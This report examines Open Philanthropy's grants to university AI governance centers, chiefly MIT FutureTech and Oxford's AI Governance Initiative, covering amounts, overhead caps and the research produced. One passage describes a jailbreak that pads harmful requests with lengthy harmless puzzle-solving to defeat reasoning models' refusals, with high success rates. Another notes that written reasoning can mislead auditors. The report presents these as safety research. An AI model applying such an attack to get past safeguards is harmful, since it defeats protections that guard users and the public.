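# Open Philanthropy's grants to university AI governance research centers

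## The funder, the universities and the amounts

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Among other causes, it funds work on AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Its published awards to universities for this work totaled about $32.3 million between 2017 and 2025. Roughly $20.3 million went to Neil Thompson's FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies how fast computing and AI improve and how that improvement affects the economy. About $5.4 million went to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Law schools, policy schools and security centers shared most of the rest.

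Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). On November 18, 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said the couple had given over $4 billion with its help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The university awards are under one percent of that total. Other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. The old program areas are now funds that outside donors can join.

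For most grants, Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a project and recommend funding it, and another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, runs its own checks and pays the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5 percent of grants that receive conditional internal approval have been funded. The recommended amount is therefore a good guide to the amount paid.

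Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015 and filed its governance grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The interest in catastrophe persists. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, invited academics and others to propose work in six areas, on the condition that it bear on catastrophic risk:

- technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support governance, such as ways to evaluate models or verify compliance with rules
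- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modeling

Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance grantmaking to keep growing in 2026, but shifted staff time from open calls to finding projects itself.

A center is university-based if the university holds the award and employs the researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Oxford but is now an independent nonprofit, so it does not qualify. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is legally part of the university, but it writes mainly for government and is closer to a policy think tank.

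### The awards

The early grants were modest and tended to support individual scholars. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who was to spend part of the following year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another gift, to Oxford, paid for him to continue there. The largest award of this period went to two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a plan to hire two fellows for three years.

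The next grants were for work on security and standards. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) received a small planning grant in September 2020 and a larger one afterward. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* records a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, which a second grant extended. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, received three awards, including those recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards* and *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. Each came with a grant for related work to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, so the CLTC figures understate what the funder spent on this work.

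The first award to MIT, in November 2020, paid for three defined projects. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended 24 times as much for Thompson to hire staff and expand the lab. This second award was much larger than any earlier university award for AI governance.

By 2025 the funder was backing new programs elsewhere. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, the March 2025 grant was for creating a technical AI governance program with places for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Three months later, the funder made an award to the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. The figures for that award come from Longterm Wiki's *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* (2026), a third-party copy of the funder's records. The dates of two smaller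 awards also come from that website, in Longterm Wiki's *Grant fMMStl4R8m* for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (Thompson) | Nov 2020 | $550,688 | Not stated | Effect of better algorithms on growth; data on machine learning performance and compute; cost models | Open Philanthropy |
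| MIT (Thompson) | Mar 2022 | $13,277,348 | Four years | Modeling trends and impacts of AI and computing; new staff | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT (Thompson) | Jul 2023 | $2,911,324 | Four years | Modeling trends and impacts of AI and computing | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT (Thompson) | Jan 2025 | $3,600,000 | Not stated | Modeling trends and impacts of AI and computing | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Mar 2025 | £4,251,555 (about $5,423,018) | Four years | New technical AI governance program | Good Ventures |
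| Oxford Martin initiative, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Not given | $35,000 | Not stated | Research activities | Open Philanthropy |
| Hebrew University, Governance of AI Lab | Jun 2025 | $2,725,000 | Not stated | AI governance and legal alignment | Longterm Wiki |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Fellows for three years | Fellowship, research and meetings on AI policy | Open Philanthropy |
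| Yale (Dafoe) | 2017 | $299,320 | Not stated | Global politics of advanced AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford, Future of Humanity Institute (Dafoe) | After the Yale gifts | £323,646 (about $429,770) | Not stated | Global politics of advanced AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford CISAC | Sep 2020 | $67,000 | Not stated | Planning projects on AI accidents and technology competition | Open Philanthropy |
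| Stanford CISAC | After Sep 2020 | $365,361 | Not stated | Hypothetical scenarios on AI and strategic stability | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley CLTC | Jul 2021 | $25,000 | Not stated | AI standards | Good Ventures |
| Berkeley CLTC | Apr 2022 | $20,000 | Not stated | AI standards | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley CLTC | Feb 2024 | $200,000 | Not stated | Risk management frameworks and AI standards | Good Ventures |
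| Georgetown University | Dec 2021 | $246,564 | Not stated | AI and cybersecurity policy fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| Georgetown University | After Dec 2021 | $239,061 | Not stated | AI and cybersecurity policy fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Pennsylvania | Sep 2023 | $110,000 | Two years | Roundtables on lessons from financial regulation | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford, Blavatnik School | Nov 2024 | $264,666 | Two years | Securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft | Open Philanthropy |
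| Touro College & University System | Not given | $19,783 | Not stated | Gabriel Weil's legal research on AI governance | Open Philanthropy |

"Compute" in the first row means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. "Legal alignment" in the Hebrew University row means using legal rules and methods to guide how AI systems behave.

The four MIT awards add up to $20,339,360. They make up 63 percent of the total, and the 2022 award alone makes up 41 percent of the total. The awards also overlap in time. If MIT spread the 2022 and 2023 awards evenly over their terms, Thompson's group had about $4 million a year from those two, not counting the January 2025 gift. On the same assumption, the Oxford program has about $1.4 million a year.

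The four-year award from 2022 ended in 2026. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its MIT awards showed the four awards to Thompson and no renewal, but it was too early to rule one out. No later award has come to light. Without a renewal, or an extension to spend leftover money, the group would depend on the 2023 award, worth about $730,000 a year until 2027, and whatever remains of the gift.

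The funder's own records differ on the amount of the 2020 MIT award. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists $275,344, exactly half of the $550,688 that Open Philanthropy lists. Open Philanthropy noted that it updated the amount in October 2021. Neither organization explains the difference. With the lower figure, the MIT total would still be just over $20 million.

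The table leaves out grants for purely technical safety research, such as $1,430,000 to MIT for work on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI models harder to fool with manipulated inputs. One borderline omission is a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for "zero-knowledge proofs", a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, for use in secure AI audits. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals counts "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms" as technical AI governance, so the Illinois grant could reasonably be included. It would add only about two percent to the total.

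A later gift also falls outside this report's scope because it supports work closer to advocacy than to research. In January 2026, the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced $700,000 from Good Ventures for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, to continue public work on AI safety through the Schwartz Reisman Institute as an ambassador for the cause.

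### Overhead

Universities charge funders for indirect costs, the general expenses of running the institution, on top of the direct costs of a project. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits that charge at universities to 10 percent of direct costs, so indirect costs can make up at most one eleventh of a grant. In Open Philanthropy's example, a $110 grant can include $10 of indirect costs, which is 10 percent of the remaining $100, but a $100 grant cannot, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90.

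Applied to MIT's 2022 award, the calculation is:

$$\frac{\$13{,}277{,}348}{11} \approx \$1.21 \text{ million}$$

At least $12.07 million would then be left for direct costs. MIT's actual budget is not public, so this calculation uses the maximum for indirect costs rather than the amount MIT charged.

Federal grants usually pay far more overhead. US universities negotiate their rates with the government, and rates above 50 percent are common at large research universities, though they apply to a narrower base that excludes equipment and most of any large subaward. Ignoring that difference, a 50 percent rate on an award of the same size would put about $4.43 million into overhead and leave $8.85 million for the project. Under the cap, the same award pays for about a third more direct research. The university still has to pay for buildings and administrators, so it must cover the shortfall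 from other funds, and in that sense it subsidizes the work.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* calls the university cap "non-negotiable" and gives 15 percent as the usual limit for other organizations. On an award of $13.28 million, that higher limit would allow about $1.73 million. Universities also wait longer to be paid than other nonprofits do. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 50 days for US universities and 22 days for other US nonprofits. Outside the US, it was 76 days for universities and 40 days for other nonprofits.

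### The limits of the public record

Open Philanthropy publicly described most of these awards in a few sentences, and the length of the description has little to do with the size of the grant. For the $550,688 grant in 2020, it named three research projects. For the $13.28 million grant in 2022, it gave the general topic and said that Thompson would hire staff and expand the lab. It did not publish a detailed case for choosing this group over others, the results it expected, or a later assessment of what the money achieved.

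Internal files probably contain a fuller case. Under the current process, the investigator writes up the argument for a grant, and senior staff discuss it before approving the grant. After payment, Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default. The investigator commonly checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form, and reviews progress again when a grant comes up for renewal. Thompson's three follow-on awards suggest that staff were satisfied with the work, but outsiders cannot examine their reasons.

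The organization used to disclose more. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but it says this "didn't scale well". According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization wrote short summaries of most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. Each fund now keeps its own database, and new entries typically appear within a few months of an award.

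Open Philanthropy does not publish every grant, so the $32.3 million is a minimum. *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives reasons for leaving a grant unpublished, including a grantee's safety or privacy and the chance that publicity would help political opponents. The last reason seems likelier to apply to contentious policy work than to measurements of computing progress, so any unpublished university grants may well be for policy work.

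Tracing the money to published research is even harder, because Coefficient Giving lets grantees decide whether to name it as a funder in their papers. A funding statement, where researchers say who paid for their work, can link a paper to the funder, but a paper without one may still have been supported by a grant.

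## The case for measuring AI progress at MIT

FutureTech's staff include computer scientists, economists and management researchers. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Neil Thompson*, he founded the group in 2019, and it has since raised over $25 million and grown to over 110 researchers. Open Philanthropy's four awards would make up about four fifths of $25 million.

MIT has also given a later starting point for FutureTech. According to *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, a notice from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), Thompson planned to use the 2022 award to launch it. Both accounts could be true if the award turned a small existing group into a large one.

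The group's other funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, which support two of its researchers, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues disclose in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Google, IBM, Amazon and Accenture are research partners, though they do not necessarily fund the group.

The case for funding this work is that governments and forecasters rely on measurements of AI progress that few people make carefully. For example, the European Union singles out models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, 2025). But developers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, after three years a developer could match a model at the EU threshold with less than a twentieth of the compute. If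 it falls much more slowly, the threshold stays useful for longer. Regulators need to know the rate to decide how often to revise the rule.

Supporters also think it matters who does the measuring. Peter Slattery, a researcher at the lab, has argued that credible and rigorous research has a disproportionately large impact. Another defender of the grants expected the main audience to be economists, policymakers, journalists and investors, who give weight to academic prestige. He or she thought expert AI forecasters would learn less. Thompson has presented his work to congressional staff, the Federal Reserve and the Pentagon, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Whether those presentations changed any decision is unknown.

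### What made training more efficient

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the clearest example of research that Open Philanthropy paid for, since its funding statement names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The study tries to explain a result from 2024, when Thompson and researchers from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed hundreds of language models. They estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but they did not show which inventions were responsible.

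Gundlach and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. If an old method needs compute $C$ and a new method needs $C/f(C)$ to do equally well, the gain is $f(C)$. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain vary with the amount of compute, whereas researchers had usually treated it as a single number.

The team began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped out features such as its optimizer and its way of encoding word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The team also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, an older type of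 network that reads text one piece at a time. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains, so the improvements partly overlap.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, and for those the team used published estimates: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. The total was still far too small:

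$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76$$

This left a gap of about 290-fold between the small-scale result and the estimate of 22,000.

The next experiments tested whether the gains grow with scale. The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and LSTMs of similar size. They then fitted a curve to show how prediction error falls as compute rises. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that error falls in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for the modern transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute:

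$$f(C) \propto C^{1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

By this formula, ten times more compute makes the advantage about 1.9 times larger. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any scale.

A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, also matters more at larger scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the rule gave too little to data and corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the correction's benefit from published formulas, without training new models. Their calculation assumes that developers had followed the old rule, which is uncertain for many models.

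The team then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correction to the balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | About 3,360 | 100% |

Dividing the total into shares requires logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88 percent. The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the rest. The periods may also differ slightly. At the earlier study's rate of one doubling every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain would take under ten years, but 2012 to 2023 spans eleven.

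The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. It covers about five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The earlier estimate of 22,000 falls inside that range. The total was less robust than the conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

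The team also did no experiments on training data, and its study stops at 2023, before reasoning models became common. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

If the result is right, it changes how to interpret past progress. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, with more compute each time but no new algorithms. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, but would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecast that extends the historical rate may therefore be counting gains that depend on buying more chips.

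Limits on compute, whether from regulation, energy shortages or the chip supply, would then slow algorithmic progress too. Small developers would also have gained much less from new algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware under Moore's law.

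In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modeled whether AI could speed up AI research enough to keep accelerating without more people or compute. For that to happen, they calculate, each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9 percent, and it appears to be rising. They also cite Gundlach's work on the possibility that a shortage of training compute will hold back progress.

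They also say algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. The switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain any of that fall, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Better data, the factor that the MIT team did not test, could explain some of it. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an article titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

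A university group also has trouble seeing what happens inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside those companies among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish more data. Outside researchers can test published methods on small models, as FutureTech did, but they cannot measure methods that companies keep secret.

### Other studies from the lab

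*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* asks whether developers with little money will keep falling further behind. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. In their model, the richer developer's lead in prediction error peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute brings less improvement. With an older estimate of how performance scales, the lead peaks after about ten years.

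The real-world evidence is mixed. Among models in a fixed price range, scores on one benchmark moved closer to the best available. In a comparison by model size, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The policy conclusion is that governments may have a limited period in which only a few companies have the most capable models, and that restricting compute may not keep those capabilities rare for long.

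*Meek Models* assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year for everyone, while *On the Origin* finds much slower progress at small scale. If the small developer's algorithms improved more slowly, the gap in the model would still close, but later.

A follow-up from the lab, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), narrows the claim further. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but can last forever on a measure without one, such as the length of task that a model can complete. In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants correct code for tasks of a few hours will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, while one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep benefiting from the most expensive ones. This makes the original result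 more useful for policy, since a regulator must first decide which measure reflects the danger.

The lab has also studied companies and jobs. In a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, researchers asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" or just use more compute. They used regressions to separate the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. In another study, researchers asked whether automation arrives as "crashing waves", with AI suddenly improving at a small set of tasks, or as "rising tides", with steadier improvement across many. Workers and governments have less time to respond to a crashing wave.

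Slattery does separate research on risks. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, started with over 700 risks, according to MIT FutureTech. In late 2025 he and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer several rounds of questions. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated the likelihood and severity of 24 risks, and judged who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. The results are expert opinions, so their value for prediction depends on how well experts can judge risks with few precedents.

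Only *On the Origin* has a confirmed link to Open Philanthropy funding. *Meek Models* has no funding statement, although its three authors also worked on the funded paper and its subject fits the purpose of the grants. Being on MIT FutureTech's publication list doesn't show that Open Philanthropy funded a study, because the lab also lists research on judges' use of Wikipedia and on venture capital in newly public companies.

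### The 2024 dispute over the grants

By July 2024, the awards totaled $16.7 million. That month, a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, questioned whether they were a good use of money. In *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, defun (2024) pointed to two of Thompson's papers, one on the computing demands of deep learning and one on the cost of computer vision systems. The second seemed irrelevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Other users thought the sum was far too large for research that mostly involved reading, modeling and writing. One thought a willingness to make risky bets could justify the small 2020 grant but not the later ones.

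Slattery replied that Open Philanthropy had funded neither paper. He wrote that the grants were for studying trends in AI and computing, which helps with safety less directly than safety research does. Much of the work was also unfinished or unpublished, since the larger awards ran for four years. Defun accepted that older papers might not reflect what the grants had achieved, but thought they were still some guide. Another commenter defended the lab's economics but admitted being surprised by the size of the awards.

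Slattery also said that policy documents widely cited the lab, and gave the 2024 Economic Report of the President as an example. *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of that report, cites a study by Maja Svanberg, Thompson and three others once, to support the point that companies may not find it worthwhile to adopt AI. That study compares the cost of automating a task with the wages of the people who do it. In their own analysis, the White House economists instead sorted jobs by how much they involve tasks that AI might affect. It is unconfirmed whether Open Philanthropy paid for the study. MIT FutureTech also reports a citation by the House of Representatives' task force on AI.

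Critics compared the lab unfavorably with Epoch AI, which had received $9.1 million from Open Philanthropy and whose work they considered better and more widely used. They treated the money awarded to MIT as if the lab had already spent it. If spending was even over the four-year terms, the lab had used only about $9.0 million by July 2024, nearly the same as Epoch's total award. Epoch may not have spent all its money either. The two groups' work is also hard to separate, because Thompson advised Epoch and co-wrote the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate. Another commenter named that study as one of Thompson's most valuable papers for reducing existential risk.

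Open Philanthropy was evidently not persuaded by the complaint about relevance, since it recommended another $3.6 million six months after the post (Open Philanthropy 2025). Ten months after the recommendation, the lab released *On the Origin*, which weakens the complaint because it bears directly on how fast AI could improve and whether limits on compute would slow that improvement. People concerned about catastrophic risk have good reason to care about both questions, even if the answers are still uncertain.

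The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss. The final experiments for *On the Origin* took three days on eight 2017-model graphics processors, so computing cannot have been a large expense. Most of the cost of this kind of research is probably salaries, and a group of over 110 people can spend several million dollars a year. That could be reasonable if the money produced many studies as useful as this one. But only one major paper is clearly tied to the grants, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did, or whether a smaller group could have done the same work for much less.

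## The case for training governance researchers at Oxford and in law schools

The MIT grants paid mainly for measuring AI progress. At Oxford and in two law faculties, Open Philanthropy spent more of its money on training researchers, hoping they would keep working on AI governance long after the grants ended.

Supporters of this approach argue that governments want to know how much compute a company has used, how dangerous a model is, and whether another country is keeping to an agreement, but often nobody has a reliable way to find out. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and described significant gaps between what governments want to do and what the available tools allow. Closing those gaps takes people who understand both the technology and the policy. Otherwise, an engineer may build a tamper-resistant chip without knowing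 what an inspector would need to learn from it, or a lawyer may draft an audit rule that would force companies to expose their trade secrets.

Universities can award doctorates to such people and appoint some of them to the faculty, where they supervise the next students. In December 2024, before the Oxford grant, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* said that governments, industry and philanthropists seemed to be investing too little in this training. The initiative's recruitment material, *Why TAIG?*, says that technical researchers who understand policy are in "extremely high demand", but gives no hiring figures. The program has no graduates yet because its first cohort is only in its second year.

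### The Oxford program

The initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which supports research on global problems. Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, co-direct it. In March 2025, the month of the award, the initiative and Oxford's Department of Engineering Science launched the technical program. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher who had just joined, leads the program.

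The initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes two routes for students. Those on the direct route propose their own project to the engineering or computer science department and take courses only if they need them. Others enter through AIMS, an existing doctoral program in autonomous machines, and spend a year on advanced technical courses before the initiative matches them to a governance project it considers a priority. Every student has one technical supervisor and one from governance, policy or law, and receives money for compute. Topics include privacy-preserving audits, model evaluation, information security and the oversight of data centers.

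The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative first expected to fund seven doctorates a year. In the *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025), it planned for four to eight. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) announced the first cohort on November 12, 2025: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul. The program's website, which the initiative updated later, lists eight doctoral affiliates, including everyone in that cohort except Smith. The other two, Ben Bucknall and Aidan O'Gara, were already at Oxford.

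Seven students a year is a lot for this grant to support. Suppose fees and living costs come to £50,000 a year for each student, a plausible figure for someone who pays overseas fees. One cohort on four-year studentships would then cost:

$$7 \times 4 \times £50{,}000 = £1.4 \text{ million}$$

If Oxford charged the maximum overhead, the award would cover fewer than three cohorts and leave nothing for the postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty it is also meant to support. The initiative recently offered a postdoc £49,119 to £58,265 a year, according to the *Vacancies* page of TSG Lab, an Oxford research group.

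The grant also ends before the studentships do. It runs for four years from March 2025, but a student who started a four-year studentship that October will finish in about autumn 2029. AIMS CDT's *Industry studentships* advertises another place for October 2027, which would last until 2031. Oxford may have set money aside or may be counting on a renewal. It may also be sharing the cost, since AIMS is a center of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, and applicants can compete for departmental funding. Open Philanthropy therefore may not be paying for every student.

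The program has also tried to build a field beyond Oxford. Its 2025 workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a large machine learning conference, received 80 submissions and accepted 64 as posters. The speakers included Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU AI Office.

### Research by people in the program

Barez and colleagues produced the clearest experimental result, in a paper called *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and earlier research had suggested that extra reasoning also makes them better at refusing harmful requests. Barez's team found that an attacker can use the reasoning to get past a model's safeguards. They padded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and tried them on four models, using a standard test set called HarmBench. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports these success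 rates:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% |
| GPT o4 mini | 94% |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% |

A regulator therefore shouldn't treat longer reasoning alone as a safeguard. But all four models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist the attack.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and others argued that a model's written reasoning can mislead an auditor who reads it to learn why the model gave an answer. They also argued that such reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. An audit rule that relied on it could pass a model whose real reasons were different.

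O'Gara works on hardware, with Osborne and Trager as supervisors. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, asked how chips could help an outsider check what an AI developer is doing. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could target them without touching most electronics. The report describes four possible functions:

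- private but verifiable reports on a training run, such as how much compute it used
- checks on which chips are connected to one another, with a possible limit on the number
- location reports, so that an owner can prove a chip has not been smuggled
- licenses without which a chip will not perform certain operations

O'Gara and colleagues concluded that all four functions need more research, especially on stopping a well-equipped attacker, possibly a state, from tampering with the chip. They also warned that governments could misuse them for surveillance. The report is a research agenda and contains no new experiments. It came out of a workshop in August 2024, seven months before the grant.

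*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is a later proposal that moves the checking from the chip to the cable. A device on every data line into or out of a data center would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. An inspector could later demand the original data and compare them with the recorded hash, so the operator could not pass off more innocent data as the original. The initiative published the paper, but none of its five authors appears on the technical program's list of people.

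Good Ventures links the grant to the whole program, and no individual paper has a confirmed link to the grant. Barez's two papers are the most likely to have one, because he leads the program and both came out after it began. Much of the initiative's better-known work predates the grant. Six months before the award, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) set out the agenda that the program now asks applicants to read.

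The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on long-term risks, also gave the initiative $311,000 in 2025, about 23 percent of the Open Philanthropy grant's annual average. South Korea's government supported one of the initiative's reports, on digital rights.

### Claims of influence

The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) says the initiative has affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI institute and is helping set the agenda of the global AI summits.

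Other organizations' websites support some of these claims. The AI Standards Hub lists Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher at the initiative, as a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code, so this is probably the initiative's most consequential policy work. Benjamin Bucknall was a technical advisor at the UK institute, according to his biography from MATS, a research training program. Both sources are short biographies, which people often write themselves.

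The initiative's own examples from the two offices are Leonie Koessler, a seconded expert at the EU AI Office, and Claire Dennis, who joined the UK institute as strategy lead for the International AI Safety Report. Both appointments, like Ziosi's, came before the grant. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) also lists Dennis under GovAI, so GovAI could claim credit for her appointment too.

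"Affiliate" here includes people who came to Oxford after working in government. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK institute while working in government and later became a visiting fellow at Oxford. Henry de Zoete advised the British prime minister on AI before becoming a senior adviser to the initiative. Their experience is surely useful to students, but it is not evidence that Oxford's research or training got them into government.

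The India claim relies on the grantee's own account. In autumn 2025 the initiative held a closed meeting in New Delhi with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. It says India's technology ministry designated this an official pre-summit event, and that the government's principal scientific adviser took part. If so, the initiative had real access to the organizers. But the Oxford Martin School gives no example of an agenda item that came out of the meeting. In 2026 the School also reported that its researchers had told members of Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the most advanced AI. This is again evidence that the researchers reached policymakers, but there is no sign yet that they changed a decision.

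### The law grants

Enough time has passed since the UCLA grant to see what the people it supported went on to do. Edward Parson and Richard Re chose Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide as the fellows. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman expected that if AI took over more of judges' work, courts would favor standardized outcomes over discretion. They warned that the public's idea of justice could shift in the same direction.

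Both fellows became law professors, Solow-Niederman at George Washington University and Zeide at the University of Nebraska. Re moved to the University of Virginia, and Open Philanthropy has published no second AI governance award to UCLA. The fellows' careers have outlasted the project, roughly as supporters of training would predict. But they might have become professors anyway, since fellowships are a common route into law teaching and both women were already qualified lawyers. A funder may also have little say over what the people it trains study ten years later. Both women's later research has dealt largely with privacy, and in Zeide's case education, which are worthwhile subjects but some distance from the catastrophic risks that led Open Philanthropy to fund AI governance.

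The 2025 award to Noam Kolt's lab at the Hebrew University is for a narrower subject, legal alignment. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and researchers have proposed several ways to use law to help solve it. Developers could train systems to obey existing legal rules made by legitimate institutions. They could borrow the methods judges use to interpret vague texts, since a company's written instructions to a model will never cover every case. They could also copy legal arrangements for trust, such as the duty of loyalty that lawyers owe clients and trustees owe beneficiaries.

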